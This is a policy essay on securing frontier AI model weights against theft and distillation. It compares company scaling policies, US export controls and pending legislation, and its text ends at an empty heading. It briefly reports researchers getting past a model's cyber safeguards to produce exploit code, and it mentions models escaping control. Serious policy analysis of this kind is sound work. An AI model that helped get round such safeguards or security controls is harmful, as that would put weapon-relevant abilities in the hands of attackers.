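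In October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this, along with better detection and charges for some malicious requests, reduced the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure. It also covers only Anthropic's own service, and a distiller can switch to another company's model or buy records of legitimate users' conversations with Claude. For that reason, Anthropic has asked other American developers to adopt similar defences.

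Congress has concentrated on punishing distillers. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract American models' abilities. The government could then consider imposing financial sanctions on them or adding them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts what American companies may sell to a firm, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, a day before the White House memorandum. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation.

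Other proposals would reduce the reward by closing off government customers. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. An American company that trained on answers from Moonshot's Kimi could therefore lose defence contracts, depending on how officials interpret "substantially". The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would ban Chinese models and software built on them across the whole federal government.

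*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, calls for tying the response to chip access as well. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule is mainly meant to close a gap in the chip controls, but it could also leave distillers with less computing power for training on the answers they collect.

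The AI Cyber Defense Act takes a milder approach. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on October 22. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. A common definition would help with Lambert's complaint if it separated fraud from ordinary training on synthetic data. Whitesides argues that every month China is delayed is another month to build safeguards.

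The bill would give NIST 180 days after enactment to begin working with companies on protecting models, and a year to publish the standards once they were ready, but no deadline for writing them, according to MeriTalk. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner forecasts, the standards could easily come too late. The bill went to the House science committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January. Whitesides could then reintroduce it, with his own party in control of both chambers.

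## Company policies that raise security as models become more capable

AI companies already have voluntary policies that cover the theft of weights. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to protect a model better if the model became capable of certain kinds of serious harm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

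Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2047 can both accept such a promise, because the company has to add the extra security only when a model reaches the threshold. If dangerous models arrive late, the company won't have paid for strong defences too early.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires stronger security when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic would test a model thoroughly once it was notably more capable than the last one tested, defined as four times the effective compute or six months of other improvements. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was well below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If the required security wasn't ready, Anthropic would take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and delete the weights if those measures failed.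 It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, before it had decided whether the model needed it. The model would need ASL-3 if it could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model had not needed ASL-3, but Anthropic had seen at the time that the next ones might.

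The standard added more than 100 security controls. According to Anthropic's report, employees who want access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. Their permission later expires. Work computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. Security and related work occupied 5.2 per cent of its staff, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need.

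Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with generic methods. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic widened that last exclusion in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes the people best placed to copy the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few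 employees could steal a model. However, if even one of them published the weights, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards.

The exclusion of states is easier to defend, because Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that such a model would not add much to a state's ability to do harm. A state might also want a model to speed up its own AI research, and version 2.2 had a separate threshold for that. Once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level thieves. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved.

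### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list unilaterally. The table compares the old requirements with those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The second and third thresholds are worded differently in the two versions.

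| What the model can do | Security required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommendation for the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Give expert teams major help with such weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
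| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of all internal AI development | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic used to make protection against states a condition of going ahead with a model that accelerates AI research, but now recommends it instead. The company promises to carry out research projects, monitor its own development work and publish reports on risk. These measures could make theft harder, but Anthropic can keep all of these promises and still have weights that a state could steal.

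The industry list makes an unusual exception for developers and states bound by a credible safety regime, which would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If China joined such a regime, an American company could meet the recommendation without being able to keep Chinese intelligence out. This resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' view that inspection could partly replace secrecy, and it depends just as much on whether anyone could check that the other side was complying.

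### When AI research counts as automated

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the AI research threshold in one of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, probably because of automation, with the trend pointing to still more acceleration. Anthropic compares the new speed with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In its example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one would mean growth of

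9² = 81

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic would correspond to 9^1.9, or about 65. This figure looks close to the threshold but is not directly comparable to it, because the estimate covers only well-defined tasks and the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole.

Such judgements have proved difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was an earlier threshold in its old policy, but said that ruling this out increasingly required subjective assessments. It has revised the definition of the current threshold twice since February. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes, so that overall progress stays constant.

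That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it is a poor guide to what a thief would gain. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and the company's model keeps it at the old speed. Overall progress hasn't accelerated, so the model is below the threshold. Yet research is twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a rival with enough chips but no comparable model could get the same benefit by stealing this one.

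### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the same conditional design, and the 2025 versions of both made automated AI research a trigger for stronger security. Google DeepMind recommended security in line with RAND's SL3 for a model that substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a team of its AI researchers at a similar cost. It recommended only SL2 for models that helped with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It explained that a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build still more powerful ones. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind tied its security levels most directly to the kind of theft that worries people who expect AGI soon.

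OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reached High in self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI would then apply its own set of security controls. A model reached Critical in self-improvement if it could fully automate AI research, or if it allowed a new generation of models to be developed in a fifth of the time. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so the 2025 terms may no longer be in force.

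### The objection from delay

Aschenbrenner's point that a company can't build state-proof security on the day it needs it is a serious problem for conditional promises. Let s be the time it takes to build the required security, and w the warning that the company gets before a model crosses the threshold. The security is late by

s − w

For ASL-3, the warning time and the time needed to put the security in place were about equal. Anthropic published its plans for the standard in October 2024, when some of the measures were already in place, and activated it seven months later. RAND estimated that SL5 would take about five years. If work on SL5 starts only when tests give six months' warning, it will finish about four and a half years late.

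A company can get more warning by setting an earlier trigger. In version 2.2, Anthropic did this for ASL-3 by aiming to have the security ready, or nearly ready, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A template policy from METR has developers adopt their safeguards before a model becomes hazardous, and lists automated AI research among the hazards. Anthropic now says earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible, but version 3.4 doesn't include any for AI research.

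Defences that can withstand state attackers take five years to build, so a company that wants to set an early trigger for them has to estimate what its models will be able to do in five years. Tying security to capability therefore avoids the argument about timelines only for security that a company can put in place quickly.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its target date for a major hardening of its internal systems against weight theft and other attacks is 1 July 2027, which could be several months too late. It aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements, and the published goal doesn't mention a RAND security level.

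The same document shows how hard the last steps are. One of Anthropic's projects was to try doing its research under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it postponed the first phase, due that month, to September so that staff could work on general hardening. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more optimistic. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions slow work down, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on physical security, which was also part of the plan. Running finished models in isolation is easier than doing research that way, as RAND's later study suggested, and Anthropic has not announced a date for moving its research onto isolated networks.

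### Whether one company can bear the cost

The companies mainly answer the objection by saying that no developer can solve the problem alone. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) writes that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It says it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had called its required safeguards achievable with enough investment and planning. RAND's judgement also doesn't fully support Anthropic's argument, because it concerns SL5, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

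Anthropic has a better argument about pauses. If one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Something similar is true of theft when several companies have equally good models. Suppose there are three, and a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting at least one model is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

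If one company cuts its risk to 5 per cent, the state's chance falls only to about 76 per cent, but if all three do, it falls to about 14 per cent. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field and said that one developer's precautions do much less good if others don't take them.

This argument doesn't apply to a company that is well ahead, since a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else. Version 3.4 partly reflects this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are well protected, it will delay until its own protection matches theirs. If rivals are close behind and some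 are poorly protected, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. This last case is the most likely, since the leading American companies are usually within months of one another.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, and objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

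### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the policies, compare versions and see whether a company meets its published deadlines, but they can't see whether the limits on outgoing data work or how long a skilled intruder would need to reach the weights. Companies have good reason to keep such details private, because attackers would use them. Anthropic's security report lists outside audits and several certifications, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. These show that the company follows recognised procedures, but they aren't public tests of whether a state could steal a model.

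Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and show the full text to at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the report, but only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust that oversees Anthropic can also ask for a review. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, without judging the results. Since Anthropic decides when a model has crossed the threshold, it largely decides when the mandatory review begins.

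In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential material audit whole companies, including their information security. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the researchers think neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, a government that wants to know whether a company's weights are safe from China has to rely on the company for much of the answer.

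## Export controls on model weights in January 2025 and June 2026

A company can rewrite its own security policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The US government can set binding conditions without a new law by treating a model as a strategic good and requiring a licence to export it. The Commerce Department has tried this twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the weights of the most powerful models, but withdrew it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to two models without a licence, then lifted the order 18 days later.

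### Which weights the 2025 rule covered

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before President Biden left office. Much of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications) to the list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to send such weights to any country. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse the rest.

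The bureau chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace, whereas a rival can often read about a model's design or work it out. Officials also thought losing a single copy, for instance to terrorists, could do permanent harm. They believed each copy stored abroad added some risk of theft, even if a trusted company in an allied country held it.

Companies based in the United States or the 18 other countries could store weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the storage site was secure. The site had to meet requirements for chip and data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence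 Diffusion* (2025) lists FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, among the requirements for data centres. FedRAMP High doesn't require the completely isolated network of RAND's SL5, so it would probably not have stopped the most capable states from stealing weights. But companies could not have relaxed this requirement by changing their own policies.

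### Why the control on each model would have expired

The rule exempted open-weight models. In January 2025 officials knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and C_open is the number needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, the control applied only if

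C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ C_open

As open models improved, C_open would have risen and older closed models would have dropped out of the control. If open models stayed about six months behind, a leading closed model would have been controlled for about that long. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, would probably have freed some American models released the previous winter. The rule therefore protected the American lead without permanently restricting any particular ability.

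A threshold based on computing power could miss capable models as training methods improved. If methods keep improving at the rate that RAND cites, a developer could, after two years, match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with about an eighth as many, well below the threshold. Officials called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and said they would consider better measures. The exemption for models weaker than the best open one would have made this gap matter less, but only where open models had already caught up.

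### What the two administrations assumed about timing

Without predicting when AGI would arrive, Biden's officials expected the next generation of models, those above the threshold, to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for example by building chemical or biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. They also set limits on chip exports up to 2027. For approved foreign data-centre companies outside the 18 countries, the limits in each country were meant to allow clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. Officials wanted to use the delay to study each generation's risks and develop protections before its weights spread around the world.

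That delay matters most to people who expect AGI soon, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also accepted part of the argument for wide adoption. It wrote that foreign firms might find beneficial uses that American firms would miss, and it let foreign customers use even the most advanced models over the internet.

President Trump's Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The deadline for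 meeting the security conditions for weights was January 2026, so no company ever had to meet them.

The department objected to the burden of the controls, which doesn't show how it expected AI to develop. Someone who expects a race to AGI could object because paperwork might slow the American companies, and someone who expects gradual diffusion could object because licences might drive foreign customers to Chinese models.

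### The directive to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

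Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is right, the order did not keep anyone from getting the ability Amazon reported, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The 2025 rule would have taken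 the open model into account, since it exempted closed models that were no better than open ones, but Fable was far ahead of Kimi K2.7 in other respects.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

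On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the risk that the model would end up with someone else. The same day, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, at the government's request but without an order. The department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on June 30, and access resumed on July 1.

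In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the withdrawal letter quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic has publicly committed to work on a voluntary security standard for the industry, but not to any specific level of protection for its weights.

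The directive responded to what people could already do with a model in June 2026, so the argument for it did not depend on AGI arriving soon. The table shows how much it differed from the 2025 rule.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of closed models above a computing threshold | Two named Anthropic models |
| Foreign customers using a model over the internet | No new restrictions | Licence required |
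| Foreign employees of American companies | Exempt | Licence required |
| Security conditions for stored weights | Yes, for copies sent abroad without a licence | None made public |
| Time to comply | Four months, or a year for the security conditions | About 90 minutes |

### Whether it was the first such control

The directive was the first export control on AI models that the Commerce Department is known to have enforced. The 2025 rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies never had to comply with it. The Indian Express overlooked that rule when it called the directive the first major use of export control law directly against AI models, not chips or other hardware. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes the narrower and more defensible claim that the department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct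 from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export. According to Just Security, the department regularly sends private letters requiring licences, for instance for chip equipment going to China, but none had been as broad as the directive.

The department may have exceeded its powers. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely is not an export.

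The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rule on foreigners inside the United States does not cover the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, and the department lifted it a week later.

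The legal case is stronger for weights because, according to the essay, giving someone access to them probably does count as releasing technology. If so, the government withdrew a control that fitted export law better than the one it later enforced.

### What a licence requirement can do about theft

Export controls can make model weights harder to steal, even though thieves don't apply for export licences. The controls can reduce the number of copies in badly protected places or make companies protect the copies better. The 2025 rule would have done some of both, but only for copies outside the United States.

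Suppose a company keeps its weights at four American sites and four foreign ones, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given year. The chance of losing at least one copy is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 per cent

In this invented example, if export conditions cut the risk at each foreign site to 1 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 22 per cent. Removing every foreign copy would still leave it at nearly 19 per cent, because the American sites would be no safer. Linwei Ding copied Google's files while working in the United States, and a spy could copy weights in the same way. A rule meant to stop theft would have to cover domestic sites too.

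Export control is better at stopping a company from knowingly giving a model to the wrong customer, but customers can disguise who they are. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Legal restrictions on the parent companies did not cover these subsidiaries. The 2025 rule would have required a licence to send controlled weights to such a subsidiary, because it applied according to where the ultimate parent company was based, but the subsidiary could still have used the models over the internet. The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, in which the Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers despite export controls.

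Broad controls can also weaken the defence that a lead is supposed to make possible. Axios reports that losing Mythos and Fable reduced the cyber capabilities of American allies. If open models take about six months to catch up, an 18-day suspension uses up a tenth of the time defenders have to repair their software first. That might be justified if it stops a dangerous leak, but it is harder to justify if other available models can already do the same thing.

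The government could withdraw Fable in one evening only because every copy was on machines run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. It could not have withdrawn a stolen copy. People who expect much more dangerous models soon may want the government to be able to stop access at short notice, which is possible only if the weights are already secure when the order is given.

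## Laws and bills that would require laboratories to secure their models

Export controls do little to protect the copies of model weights in a company's American data centres. To protect those, lawmakers have to regulate the company itself. California's legislature tried in 2024, and since then other states, the European Union and Congress have written rules that mention model weights. As of early December 2026, no American law set a fixed standard of weight security for all frontier developers. Most of the rules require a company to describe its defences and follow its own plan. Other similar-sounding bills would require companies to submit models for testing, which does not protect the weights.

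### State laws that ask companies to describe their defences

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, contained the most direct duty to secure models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed reasonable technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often a state, that keeps trying by different routes. The word "reasonable" set no specific level of security, but a developer could hardly have excluded state attackers, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does when a state targets the company specifically.

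Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires much less. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The wording covers both employees and foreign spies, but a company can comply by describing and maintaining modest defences. It has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so China could steal a model and use it for AI research without the company having to tell California.

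In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have required large developers to describe protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the spring of 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

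### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its security chapter requires them to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outside attackers and any others they expect. A draft from March 2025 had named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, and the attackers that the final code requires developers to list are much the same as those SL3 covers.

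The European code also requires a developer to consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A company that expects to automate AI research within two years would find it harder to justify leaving foreign intelligence services off its list than one that expects slow progress. The code therefore makes a developer's forecast part of its legal position. Like the American export rule of January 2025, it exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can already download.

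### What the Pentagon can require of its suppliers

The strongest American wording is in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause.

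Section 1513 is also unusual in protecting algorithmic secrets. Besides weights, it covers source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms". A contractor might therefore have to limit what its own researchers know, as RAND recommends. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon is to add the framework to its purchasing rules and to an existing programme that assesses contractors' cybersecurity.

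Section 1513 applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop and run them. An AI company that sells the Pentagon one model could leave an unreleased research model outside the framework, even if that model would be worth more to a thief. The Secretary's progress report was due in June 2026, 180 days after enactment, but the section sets no deadline for finishing the framework.

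Section 6601 of the same act also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to Lawfare. The guidance covers the attackers that matter most to people who expect AGI soon, but companies don't have to follow it.

The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206. The bill would set up a programme to track and repair faults in the department's AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also lists a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, a separate Senate bill, S. 4656, would define theft of weights or unauthorised access to them as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models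 to the department it covers. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the final defence act, and Lau and colleagues describe a push to add chip export restrictions.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill that comes closest to imposing a general duty to protect weights is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The framework would have to include cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

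This wording is close to California's, but a new under secretary of commerce would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks by regulation. The official could, for example, require every large developer to protect its weights against organised criminals. The bill doesn't specify a type of attacker or a level of security, so the strength of the duty would depend on those regulations.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. Anthropic would no longer decide when its mandatory outside review begins.

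The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition includes risks from the way a developer stores its model, so a verifier could object if terrorists might be able to steal the weights. But if China stole a model and used it only to speed up its own research, the United States could lose its lead without any such incident. A verifier could therefore approve defences that would stop terrorists but not Chinese intelligence. That would be close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, whether or not the sponsors intended it.

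The bill is stricter about reporting. A developer would have to tell the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone had gained unauthorised access to its weights. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that this duty applies even if nobody has been harmed. From 2028 the under secretary would give Congress and the president an anonymised annual summary of such incidents. The duty would not cover failed attempts, although these could show how hard foreign services are trying.

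The measures also differ in how quickly they would bring a theft to light and who would check the defences.

| Measure | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours, if the theft increased the risk of mass harm | An outside auditor each year |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | The state attorney general can sue, but no outside audit is required |
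| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours for a reportable incident | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious breach | The European Commission's AI Office |
| US defence act, Section 1513 | Left to the Pentagon's framework | The Pentagon's contractor assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed | An outside auditor each year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

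If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until late August to issue the minimum requirements. Large developers would have until March 2028 to put their frameworks into effect and hire an auditor. If writing the rules for licensing verifiers took the full 180 days allowed, the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until late August 2028 at the earliest. The whole system would come too late for someone who expects AGI in 2027, and companies would still need years to build anything close to SL5. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would see little harm in the delay.

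### Testing a model does not secure it

The American AI Security Act is mainly about testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

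The review would show what a customer or a thief could do with the model, but it would not make the weights harder to steal. It would also come just before release, when the company might already have been using the model for months. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 while OpenBrain is keeping it for its own research, so a requirement to test models before release would not yet have applied.

Testing could make theft slightly easier if the agency kept its own copy of the weights, but it would add less risk if government testers worked on the company's machines. Test results could also show which models need the strongest protection, much as the thresholds in company policies do. A law could require both testing and security, but passing a test for dangerous abilities does not show that a company can prevent theft of its model.

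Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. The developer could not use this switch on a stolen copy running elsewhere. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it would not apply to an unreleased research model.

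### Ro Khanna's letters

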